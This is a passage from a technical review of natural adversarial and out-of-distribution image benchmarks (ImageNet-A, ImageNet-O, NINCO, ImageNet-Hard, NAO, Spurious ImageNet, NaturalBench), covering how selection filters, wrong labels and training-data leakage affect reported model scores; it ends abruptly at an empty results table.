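That figure is rough, partly because Taori and colleagues measure ordinary accuracy only on the 200 classes of ImageNet-A. It is probably also too high. ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, the filtering model, and was trained on the same images, so the filter lowered its score too. An unrelated model would look robust by comparison even if it had no special ability.

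### Data, size and resolution

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that training on more varied data was the only approach that improved robustness on several natural test sets, though it didn't always work. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, while Noisy Student, which also used JFT, had 1.1 on ImageNetV2.

The number of images seems to matter less than their variety. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change. In 2020 they wrote that even training on 1,000 times more data was far from closing the robustness gaps. That is no longer true of ImageNet-A.

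Captions may help too, because they describe things a single label leaves out. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains simple classifiers on the features of existing networks, using 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, and tests them on four altered or newly collected test sets. With the middle-sized Perception Encoder, average accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 61.6% for the best CLIP method. Adding features from DINOv3, a network that learns from images without captions, lowered the average to 81.8%. But adding them helped a smaller Perception Encoder on every test set, so captions don't always make other features redundant.

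Size clearly helps, but training can make up for much of a difference in size. EVA 18B, with 17.5 billion parameters in its image network, scores 87.3% on ImageNet-A, while the middle-sized Perception Encoder, with 0.3 billion, scores 89.0%. The smaller model benefited from training on the outputs of a larger Perception Encoder, which added about three points, and from larger input images, at 336 pixels per side instead of 224.

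The best evidence on resolution comes from Bolya and colleagues, who made eight changes to the training and design of a standard CLIP-type model without adding data or computation. Its score on ImageNet-A rose from 68.3% to 82.8%, while its score on ImageNet rose by only 2.4 points. The largest gain came from adding a final stage of training at 336 pixels, which raised the ImageNet-A score from 73.5% to 79.2% and the ImageNet score by half a point. This is consistent with many objects in ImageNet-A being too small to recognise at low resolution, as the cropping and zooming experiments also suggest.

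Resolution accounts for about 40% of the gain in this experiment, but for much less of the rise since 2019. The starting model already scored 68.3% at 224 pixels, and LiT-22B reached 90.1% at the same resolution. Heavier random cropping combined with changes in brightness and saturation added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-A, but 2.4 on ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in unusual positions. The small gain on ImageNet-A suggests that misleading colours may not cause a large share of the remaining errors, since training with varied colours would then probably have helped more.

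A small amount of the right data can still help a strong model. Bolya and colleagues trained their largest encoder further on 22 million videos with detailed captions, which raised its score from 91.2% to 92.6%. They credit the close match between captions and videos. Using several frames from each video may also have helped. The method averages the features of eight frames and matches the average to one caption, which could discourage predictions that change from frame to frame, like those for the swimming alligator. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

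### Test images in the training data

Another possible reason for the rise is that training data collected from the web may include some of ImageNet-A's photographs, which came from public websites. Li and colleagues raise this risk but don't measure it.

Leaked photographs are unlikely to explain Noisy Student's result. If any were in JFT, the student trained on the labels its teacher predicted for them rather than the correct ones. The first teacher was an EfficientNet-B7, and the EfficientNet-B7 that Li and colleagues tested classified only 38% of ImageNet-A correctly. Training on such a teacher's predictions would reproduce many of its errors in the student.

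Models that learn from captions are more exposed to contamination from test photographs in their training data, because a photograph's caption may name the object. If a training set includes a test photograph with its Flickr tags or iNaturalist label, the model could learn the answer from that text.

A simple calculation shows how much leakage this would take. Let $a$ be the accuracy a model would have without any leaked images, and let $c$ be the share of ImageNet-A that it has memorised. If the memorised images are no easier or harder than the rest, its score is

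$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that would otherwise score 80% gains one point by memorising 5% of the dataset. It would have to memorise 63% of it to reach 92.6%. Slight leakage is therefore a poor explanation for the large gains, though it could easily change the order of models a point apart.

Bolya and colleagues' eight changes are also evidence against leakage as the main explanation, because every version learned from the same 2.3 billion images. Leakage can't be ruled out completely, since a better network may also memorise more. Training a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A didn't help it classify the rest, so the risk, at least for that network, lies in copies of the test images themselves rather than in other photographs from the same websites.

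Wrong labels could be used to test whether a model has memorised the photographs. A model that has memorised a photograph with its tag is more likely to give the wrong official label than one that recognises the object. Perception Encoder's 92.6% is above the 90% that a perfect classifier would get if Guo's central estimate is right, but below the 95% it would get at the lower end of his range, so the score alone is not evidence of memorising. It would be more informative to count how often each model repeats a wrong label and compare that with models trained only on ImageNet-1K.

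### How the filtering model affects rankings

If Bowman and Dahl's objection to filtered tests applies here, selecting the images with ResNet-50 could make a different kind of network look better than it is. Tang and colleagues' rankings show a pattern of this kind. Among networks trained in the same way, these are the numbers of transformers in the top five on each test:

| Test | Filtered with ResNet-50 | Transformers in the top five |
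|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 1 |
| ImageNet-C (distorted images) | No | 0 |
| ImageNet-P (small changes between frames) | No | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | Yes | 2 |
| ImageNet-O (objects of unfamiliar classes) | Yes | 4 |

The two datasets on which transformers do best are the two that Hendrycks and colleagues filtered with a convolutional network. Swin-B rises from fifth on ordinary images to first on ImageNet-A, while a wide ResNet falls from second to outside the top five.

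Two filtered datasets are too few to prove that the filter explains the ranking, and transformers may be better at these tasks. ResNet-152 ranks fifth on ImageNet-A even though it is closely related to the filtering model. Filtering the same downloads with a Swin transformer and ranking the networks again would test the filter's effect. If the convolutional networks then ranked higher than the transformers, the current order would mostly reflect the choice of filter.

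The effect should matter less at high scores. A model that scores 92.6% correctly classifies nearly all the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, and it can't do that just by being different from ResNet-50.

### Defences against perturbations

Adversarial training, which protects a classifier against tiny perturbations, lowered ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues also found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between resistance to perturbations and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

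The effect of training on adversarially perturbed images depends on the network and on how it uses those images. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the EfficientNet-B7 trained with AdvProp beat the ordinary version by more than six points. Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training helped transformers and MLP-Mixers against natural "noise" as well as perturbations. Their natural-noise category combines ImageNet-A with ImageNet-O and two sets of distorted images, so the finding doesn't show how large the benefit is on ImageNet-A.

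Another kind of defence tries to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*, Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish ordinary ImageNet images from adversarial ones. They used 3,000 images of each kind, half for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with five network designs. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random ordinary one. A detector that guesses would have an AUC of 50%.

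Detectors trained on one of three perturbation attacks reached 55% to 76% on ImageNet-A, with an average of 67%. Detectors trained on ImageNet-A averaged 56% on the perturbed images. But the same detectors reached 91% to 97% on ImageNet-A-Plus, the cropped version of ImageNet-A.

These results suggest at most a weak connection between perturbed and natural examples. Even the high scores on ImageNet-A-Plus may have little to do with what fools classifiers. Its images are crops of ImageNet-A photographs, so a detector may have trained on the same pictures it was tested on. The ordinary images all came from ImageNet, while the natural adversarial ones came from other websites and often from later years, so a detector could learn to recognise differences in compression, image size or photographic style. Adding correctly classified photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr to the ordinary images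 would make these differences much less useful to the detector. Even a perfect detector would flag the dragonfly that a classifier labels "banana" but not correct the label.

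## ImageNet-O and unfamiliar objects that resemble known classes

A classifier should flag an image when it has no correct label for it. ResNet-50's labels include "triceratops" but not "T-Rex", so any label it gives a T-Rex is wrong. Accuracy is therefore not a useful measure for such images, but a good classifier should at least have low confidence in its predictions. ImageNet-O, the second dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues built, tests this with 2,000 out-of-distribution images, which are meant to show no objects from the ImageNet-1K classes.

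### Selecting confident mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K (often called ImageNet-21K), the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, and removed the 1,000 known classes. They ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images, kept those it wrongly assigned to one of 200 known classes with high confidence, and then chose 2,000 clear images by hand. The ImageNet-A filter instead kept images whose correct class received low confidence.

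An image of a T-Rex enters ImageNet-O if it has enough features of a triceratops, presumably including scaly skin and a heavy tail. The known class is harder to guess for other examples in the dataset, such as the photosphere (the visible surface of the Sun) and verdigris (the green coating on old copper).

Earlier tests of this kind used random noise, textures or scenes from unrelated datasets. A detector can flag some of those from small-scale image statistics, even if it cannot identify unfamiliar objects. Pictures from ImageNet-22K avoid this problem because they were collected the same way as the training images.

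### Precision, recall and chance

The test needs an anomaly score, a number that should be higher for unknown objects than for known ones. Hendrycks and colleagues use the negative of the highest confidence:

$$a(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

If the network labels an image of a T-Rex as a triceratops with 99% confidence, the image gets an anomaly score of −0.99. An image of an actual triceratops that it labels with 60% confidence gets −0.60, which is higher, so the known animal is ranked as more anomalous than the unfamiliar one.

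A detector flags every image whose score is above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it (AUPR) is the final measure. Suppose two of twelve images are unknown and have the highest and fourth-highest scores. Precision is 1/1 when the detector flags the first unknown image and 2/4 when it flags the second, and the area is roughly the average of the two, 75%.

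The known images are ImageNet's validation images for the 200 classes, 50 per class, or 10,000 in all. If the scores were random, any flagged group would contain unknown images in their overall proportion:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 16.67\%$$

Precision would stay near 16.67% at every level of recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve would be 16.67% too. The lowest possible area is $1 - 5\ln 1.2$, or about 8.8%. This would happen if every unknown image looked more familiar than every known one, which would make precision at recall $r$ equal to $r/(5+r)$.

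### The first results

These are some of the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues report:

| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O (%) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 21.86 |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9 |
| DeiT-base | 24.8 |

ResNet-50 does slightly worse than chance, and so do AlexNet and DenseNet-121, which were not used to choose the images. DeiT-base is only eight points above chance. Three other ways of detecting unknown objects didn't help. For example, using the highest logit instead of the highest confidence was slightly worse on average across more than ten models.

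The gain from ImageNet-21K means little, because ImageNet-O comes from the same collection. The network may have trained on the same T-Rex photographs, with the correct label. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against this kind of training because it makes the dataset trivial. Surprisingly, the network still scored only 21.86%, possibly because it then trained on ImageNet-1K, which did nothing to keep its confidence low on a T-Rex.

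### A test built against one detector

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers, and all the others beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O. They call the dataset strongly biased, since ResNet-50's own confidence decided which images counted as hard. (AlexNet scores below ResNet-50 in the table above, perhaps because that ResNet-50 was newly trained.)

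The filter may also favour some detectors over others. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared nine detectors on one network trained on ImageNet-1K. They used AUC, also called AUROC, to measure how well each detector separates unknown images from known ones. They also built OpenImage-O, a test set of 17,632 images collected without adversarial selection. At least two people had judged each image to lie outside ImageNet-1K.

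| Detector | ImageNet-O (%) | OpenImage-O (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 57.1 | 84.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 83.9 | 91.5 |

The Mahalanobis detector ignores the logits. It takes the features $h$ from the layer before them and measures how far they are from the average $\mu_k$ of the nearest known class, allowing for the usual spread $\Sigma$ of the features:

$$\min_k\, (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

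Softmax has no "none of these" option, so ViM adds a logit for "unknown". This logit grows as an image's features move away from the directions in which training features vary most.

Wang and colleagues argue that the logits discard information. A T-Rex may have features that no known class uses. These can have little or no effect on the logits, so the confidence in "triceratops" stays high, but they still move the image away from real triceratopses in feature space. This is plausible, and the Mahalanobis detector also won easily on an unfiltered set of textures. But its 23-point lead on ImageNet-O becomes a one-point deficit on OpenImage-O. Much of the lead probably comes from choosing images on which the highest confidence fails.

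Galil and colleagues build a separate test for each classifier, so no model gains merely by differing from ResNet-50, but the models are not all compared on the same test. They average the classifier's confidence over 150 images of each unknown class, sort the classes by that average, and form groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty. Then they test the classifier on 50 other images per class. At the hardest level, every model performs close to chance. The viceroy butterfly is one of the hard classes, and every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

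### Known objects in the unknown images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each of the commonly used test sets. After they excluded unclear cases, 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images contained an object from an ImageNet-1K class. Sometimes the classes overlap. A pickle is a cucumber, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough" although ImageNet-1K has "dough". Other images happen to include an object from a known class.

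The filter makes this problem worse, since a network can be confident about a pickle because it correctly recognises a cucumber. Selection by hand evidently removed many such images, because they made up 27% to 53% of each of five other test sets built from ImageNet classes. In one of these, which Galil and colleagues had filtered by class rather than image by image, the share was 38.2%.

The 20.2% figure is probably too high for the original test, in which networks choose among only 200 classes. "Dough" isn't one of them, so a network that confidently labels pastry dough a bagel is still wrong. Later papers mostly use all 1,000 classes, so the full figure applies to them.

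Contamination adds noise and also penalises better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox, which is not a known class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently predicts "orange", which is a known class and is in the picture, but the test counts this as a failure to detect an unknown object. ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" and scores better because its confidence is low.

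### NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues' replacement, NINCO (for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and dropped any that might contain a known object. They also released cleaned samples of eleven older test sets, including ImageNet-O. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet-1K, and its testing platform now includes NINCO.

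Their main measure is the false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known images, and count the share of unknown images that it accepts as well. The best combination they found was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the Mahalanobis detector, which accepted 27.5% on average. The average hides some near-total failures:

| Unknown class | Known class it resembles | Accepted as known (%) |
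|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98 |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91 |
| Donut | Bagel | 84 |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73 |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69 |

Many people would also misidentify the fur seal, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel. The pictures contain enough information to tell the seals apart. A transformer trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", labelled 92% of these images correctly.

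NINCO's images come mostly from iNaturalist and other outside sources, and Yang and colleagues object that a detector could exploit differences in photographic style. They therefore built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K. They removed the known classes along with every broader or narrower class, then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones and another six reviewing the images. They dropped the viola, for example, because it looks too much like a violin. They also removed all organisms, whose categories overlap in confusing ways, so the dataset can't contain a pair like the T-Rex and the triceratops. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

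On this dataset the newer detectors had almost no advantage over the network's highest confidence. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, the highest confidence had an AUROC of 79.8%, and the best alternative had 80.7%. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 64.8%, though none of these networks had the pretraining that helped it on NINCO.

Yang and colleagues suggest that newer detectors respond more to how a picture looks than to what it shows. For example, when they zoomed in on an ostrich, a known class, the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. But ViM, which had ranked the original picture as more familiar than 99% of the unknown images, ranked the zoomed-in version above only 62%. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) similarly attributes an inflated gain in detection to the identity of the dataset.

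### Scores in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-O is still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a valuable benchmark, alongside both replacements. The most complete recent comparison comes from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, who combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors. These are the shares of unknown images that some of the classifiers accepted, each with its best detector for that dataset:

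| Classifier | ImageNet-O (%) | NINCO (%) | ImageNet-OOD (%) | Fi-ImageNet-1k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 31.9 | 24.2 | 33.5 | 69.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6 | 18.1 | 38.4 | 64.4 |
| EVA02-L | 18.0 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 65.0 |

The scores slightly overstate performance because they come from the best detector, which nobody can pick in advance. That detector was often the one from *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances.

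EVA02-L's 18.0% on ImageNet-O falls to 12.3% on Bitterwolf and colleagues' cleaned sample. If a fifth of the images in the full dataset contain known objects, then nearly half of EVA02-L's recorded mistakes were on those images. This is a rough estimate because the cleaned sample has only 309 images.

EVA02-L was also trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of both ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and only its last layer was trained on ImageNet-1K. The two models score almost the same on NINCO, but EVA02-L is far ahead on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. Part of its lead may therefore come from training on the test images, as Hendrycks and colleagues feared.

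Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues' own test set, is much harder. It has 655 ImageNet validation images that are labeled with one of the thousand classes but show something else, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labeled "electric ray". To build it, they started from the images that had no class in Volkov and colleagues' re-annotation, and required annotators to agree on what each one showed. Even among the 474 images that the re-annotation had marked as outside ImageNet-1K, 197 contained an object from a known class.

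ImageNet's original checkers accepted these 655 images, so the resemblance fooled people as well. The training set presumably contains similar mistakes, so a network that accepts the barb as an electric ray may only be reproducing errors in its training labels.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight CLIP-type models. Given only the names of the known classes, these models accepted 61% of ImageNet-O images on average. Adding about 24,600 other names that an image could match instead lowered this to 48%. With the correct names of the unknown classes, it fell to 19%, and to 14% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The models can evidently tell most unfamiliar objects from familiar ones when given names for the unfamiliar ones, but in practice nobody knows beforehand which names to supply.

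## Later benchmarks of naturally difficult images

CLIP labels 98.45% of ImageNet-A images correctly if it only has to be right on one of 324 zoomed views of each image. Taesiri and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-A no longer challenged models of this kind, and built a new dataset from images that CLIP still got wrong. Other researchers have collected photographs that fool object detectors, photographs that contain a feature models use as a shortcut for a class but not the class itself, and pairs of photographs for testing models that answer questions. How the researchers chose the images determines whether a wrong answer is evidence of a misleading feature or only of a difficult picture.

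### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on seven datasets and kept the images it misclassified in all 324 views. The datasets were ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, two sets of drawings and other renditions, and copies of ImageNet images with added effects such as fog, snow and noise. CLIP failed on only 1.55% of ImageNet-A, so at most about 116 of the images came from it.

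The search produced 13,925 images. Taesiri and colleagues first removed 295 that were impossible to classify, such as an entirely black image labelled "great white shark". The first author then flagged 3,133 doubtful labels, groups of students reviewed them, and the team removed another 2,280 images. Finally, they removed 370 images from overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The final dataset, ImageNet-Hard, has 10,980 images, and a model has to choose among all 1,000 classes.

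| Model | Input size, in pixels | ImageNet-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 1.86 |
| AlexNet | 224 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 14.74 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 224 | 15.93 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 18.52 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 600 | 23.20 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 800 | 39.00 |

CLIP scored near zero because it was used to filter the images. All 68 OpenCLIP models, which use CLIP's method but mostly other training data, scored below 16%, worse than even the small ViT-B/32. They seem to have scored low because they resemble the filtering model, as such models usually do. Models with larger inputs did better, but EfficientNet-L2 is also a much bigger network trained on far more images, so resolution alone can't explain its lead.

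Taesiri and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the true and predicted class names for EfficientNet-L2's errors. It classified 39.4% of the confusions as common, such as bucket and barrel, and 60.6% as rare, such as cloak and jigsaw puzzle. GPT-3.5 received only the names, so these results don't show whether anything in a picture of a cloak resembled a puzzle. A rare pair could also result from a faulty label.

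### How many of the labels are wrong

Faulty labels are common in ImageNet-Hard. Taesiri and colleagues inspected images and estimated that 14.7% of the labels were wrong. Guo matched 5,646 of the images to their originals in ImageNet's validation set and checked them against the new annotation by Volkov and colleagues. Of those with a clear verdict, 32% had no correct label among the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. For images from the other sources, one annotator who saw no model outputs found 41% of the labels wrong. That figure is less certain because the annotator could decide only 143 of 200 images.

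A simple formula explains why filtering has this effect. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels among all the candidate images, $f$ the share of candidates that pass the filter, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled candidates that pass. The share of wrong labels among the images that pass is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo applied the zoom rule to all 50,000 validation images, accepting only the original label as correct. Of the 3.3% that passed, 53.6% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. So about 16% of the wrongly labelled images passed, but only 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. With other filters, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images that passed was halved. The students' review probably explains why the released dataset has a smaller share of wrong labels than 53.6%.

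Correcting the labels does not raise the scores much. The best of the 103 models that Guo tested gets 62.5% of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images right under the official labels. It gets 70.5% if the correct classes also count, but this still rewards a model for repeating a wrong label. When Guo accepted only classes that are in the picture, and left out pictures with no ImageNet class, the score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model was now right on 26% of the images it had previously got wrong, and wrong on 13% of those it had got right, where it had been credited for naming objects that weren't there.

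Presumably the model had learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes along with its classes. Volkov and colleagues' results also suggest this. In their annotation, 2,763 validation images show a single ImageNet class that differs from the official label. The multimodal model GPT-5.4 named the right class on 46.1% of these, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, did so on 35.6%. On single-class images with a correct label, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%.

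Over the whole validation set, excluding images that show no ImageNet class, the correction raised GPT-5.4's score from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-VL's from 71.0% to 77.0%, but EVA-02's by only 0.05 points. General-purpose models are therefore better at this task than their official scores suggest, though still well behind specialised classifiers.

Volkov and colleagues also tried to estimate the number of wrong labels in datasets that nobody has fully relabelled. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree. On ordinary ImageNet images of ImageNet-A's classes, the shared answer is wrong 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A it contradicts the official label 14.80% of the time, over 3,541 images. If the two models are no less reliable there, at least

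$$(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

labels are wrong, or 5.8% of the dataset. The condition is doubtful, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose these photographs for their power to mislead networks, and two models can share a mistake. Still, 5.8% is within the range that Guo's annotator found for ImageNet-A.

Models used to check labels can miss many errors. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge 600 ImageNet-A images, and both called the label wrong on only 4.0%. They jointly caught one (7%) of the wrong labels that the human annotator had found, compared with about two thirds on hard images from ImageNet itself. Human annotators also make mistakes. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study from *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier relabelling of 625 classes. In it, when GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators on difficult images,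 they accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. The relabelling also found that about 5% of the images had no correct label.

Some images remain hard even when annotators agree that the labelled class is the only one present. Guo started with the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers get wrong, and kept the 444 on which two independent annotations agreed on this. On those 444, 36 models not used in the selection averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 22% on all 5,735.

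### Natural Adversarial Objects

In *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), Lau, Kim and colleagues applied the idea of ImageNet-A to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. They started from the 1.9 million training photographs of OpenImages, which has labelled boxes for 600 classes. They filtered these photographs with EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on MSCOCO, a standard detection dataset with 80 classes.

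A predicted box $A$ counts as matching a labelled box $B$ if their intersection over union is above 0.5:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Lau and colleagues kept the 43,860 images in which the detector was more than 80% confident about a box that matched no object or matched an object of a different class. For example, two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 3 pixels, match because they overlap in 70 pixels and together cover 130, which gives an IoU of 0.54. Five annotators then looked at each object and voted to remove wrong labels, bad boxes, drawings, and anything blurred or partly hidden. The remaining 7,934 images make up the dataset, NAO. Other annotators drew boxes around every object in these images that belongs to the 80 classes.

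The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), roughly the area under the precision-recall curve for each class, averaged over the classes. The last column here ignores detections of objects that belong to none of the 80:

| Detector | MSCOCO | NAO | NAO, unfamiliar objects ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
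| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

The errors clearly transfer, since detectors that weren't used in the filtering score about as badly as EfficientDet-D7. Most of the scores nearly double in the last column, and Faster R-CNN ends up higher than on MSCOCO, although Lau and colleagues call the effect slight. Much of NAO's difficulty evidently comes, as in ImageNet-O, from objects that belong to none of the model's classes. The detectors label a shark an airplane, a coin a clock and a moth an umbrella, and their 80 classes don't include "shark", "coin" or "moth".

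The resemblances are easy to see in these examples, and Lau and colleagues ran two experiments to test what the detectors respond to. They first replaced everything around the most confidently detected object with one of six scenes, such as a forest or a beach. Mask R-CNN's confidence hardly changed. They then swapped random patches inside the bounding box three times. EfficientDet-D7's confidence fell only modestly, and a shark with shuffled patches was still detected as an airplane.

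So backgrounds seem to matter much less to detectors than to the classifiers that improved when Li and colleagues cropped the ImageNet-A images. This makes sense, because a detector learns from boxes and a classifier from whole pictures. Lau and colleagues attribute the errors to local texture and small parts. The shuffling can't separate these two causes, because three swaps may leave a fin intact, and a fin looks like an airplane's tail because of its shape.

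### Shortcuts without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) selected images by the suspected cause of misclassification. They call a feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. One of their main examples is a bird feeder that a classifier labels "hummingbird".

To find such features, they broke down the score of each class. As described earlier, the score is a sum of products $w_{kj} h_j$, one for each feature $j$ in the network's last layer. Neuhaus and colleagues collected these products for all training images of a class and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. The score then becomes

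$$l_k(x) = \sum_m \alpha_m^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_m^{(k)}(x)$ is the amount that direction $m$ adds to the score of class $k$. One direction for "hummingbird" responds to feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the class's training images, with parts of one in another 15%.

For each class, a researcher examined ten directions by looking at the training images that activated each one most and a picture generated to activate it. The network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the same procedure on an ordinary network would produce only meaningless noise. The work took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained.

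The dataset, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of these features with 75 photographs each. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked OpenImages photographs by $\alpha$ and chose high-ranking ones that two people agreed showed the feature but not the class. At least two of four classifiers also had to predict the class. The photographs include graffiti that classifiers label "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves that they label "koala".

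A model's score for each feature is an AUC, the probability that it gives "hummingbird" more confidence on a random test photograph of a hummingbird than on a random photograph from the dataset. A model that ignores feeders should get close to 1. These are averages over the 100 features. SpuFix is a repair that subtracts a harmful direction's contribution whenever it is positive:

| Model | Original | With SpuFix |
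|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-1K only | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet-1K only | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21K only | 0.943 | 0.943 |

Training on ImageNet-21K helps, partly because "bird feeder" is a class there, so a network no longer has to treat a feeder as a sign of another class. SpuFix lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points for the adversarially trained network and by at most 0.1 for the others. It also tests the suspected cause of the errors, because it removes that cause without changing the photograph. The gain on the first network is partly to be expected, since the same directions were used to rank the photographs, so the smaller gains on other networks are better evidence.

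This evidence is much more direct than anything ImageNet-A offers. There is no hummingbird in the picture, so something else produced the label, and two people confirmed that the feeder was there. A few of the photographs Neuhaus and colleagues present are natural adversarial examples in the full sense, because they show bees on a feeder and four classifiers label them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an available label. Many others are closer to ImageNet-O, because ImageNet-1K has no correct label for them. Like ImageNet-A, the dataset can't show how often a feeder misleads a classifier, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that misled at least two of the four.

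Later work applies this approach to models that answer questions about pictures. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automatically searches for real photographs in which such a model reports an object that isn't there. Across 380 kinds of object and three models, it found more than 19,000 clusters of similar photographs, 950,000 images in all. Training one of the models further on its own failures reduced the problem. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 and object detectors to find the cues that mislead these models. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues report that the cues raise the rate of such errors more than tenfold. Removing the cues also made the models worse at recognising objects that were present, so they rely on the cues for correct answers too.

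### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench*, a set of questions about photographs, started from captioned images. A model such as CLIP gives each image $i$ and caption $t$ a similarity score $S(i,t)$. It mismatches a pair of images if, for example, $S(i_0,t_0) < S(i_0,t_1)$, which means it scores the first image as more similar to the second caption than to its own.

The builders found about 2,000 pairs of photographs that both CLIP and BLIP-2 matched to the wrong captions, and dropped around 800 in which one caption described both photographs. ChatGPT then used the captions to write questions that should have opposite answers for the two photographs. The builders kept a question only if two annotators, looking at the images, agreed on the answer. Together with pairs from a second source of photographs, this process produced 7,600 image-question pairs in English, and the builders added 2,400 in Chinese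 and Hindi.

The pairs come in groups of four, two photographs with two questions each. In an invented example, the first photograph shows a dog on a sofa and a cat on the floor, and the second shows the reverse. The questions are "Is the dog on the sofa?" and "Is the cat on the sofa?", so the right answers are yes and no for the first photograph, and no and yes for the second. NaturalBench scores the four answers in four ways:

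| Model's behaviour | Single answers | Both images right, per question | Both questions right, per image | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores the image and assumes that dogs lie on sofas and cats don't | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Makes one mistake | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A model that ignores the images can't get all four right except by answering inconsistently and being lucky. GPT-3.5, without access to the images, stayed at chance even after training on half of the questions. These are some of the results for models that do see them:

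| | Single answers (%) | All four right (%) |
|---|---|---|
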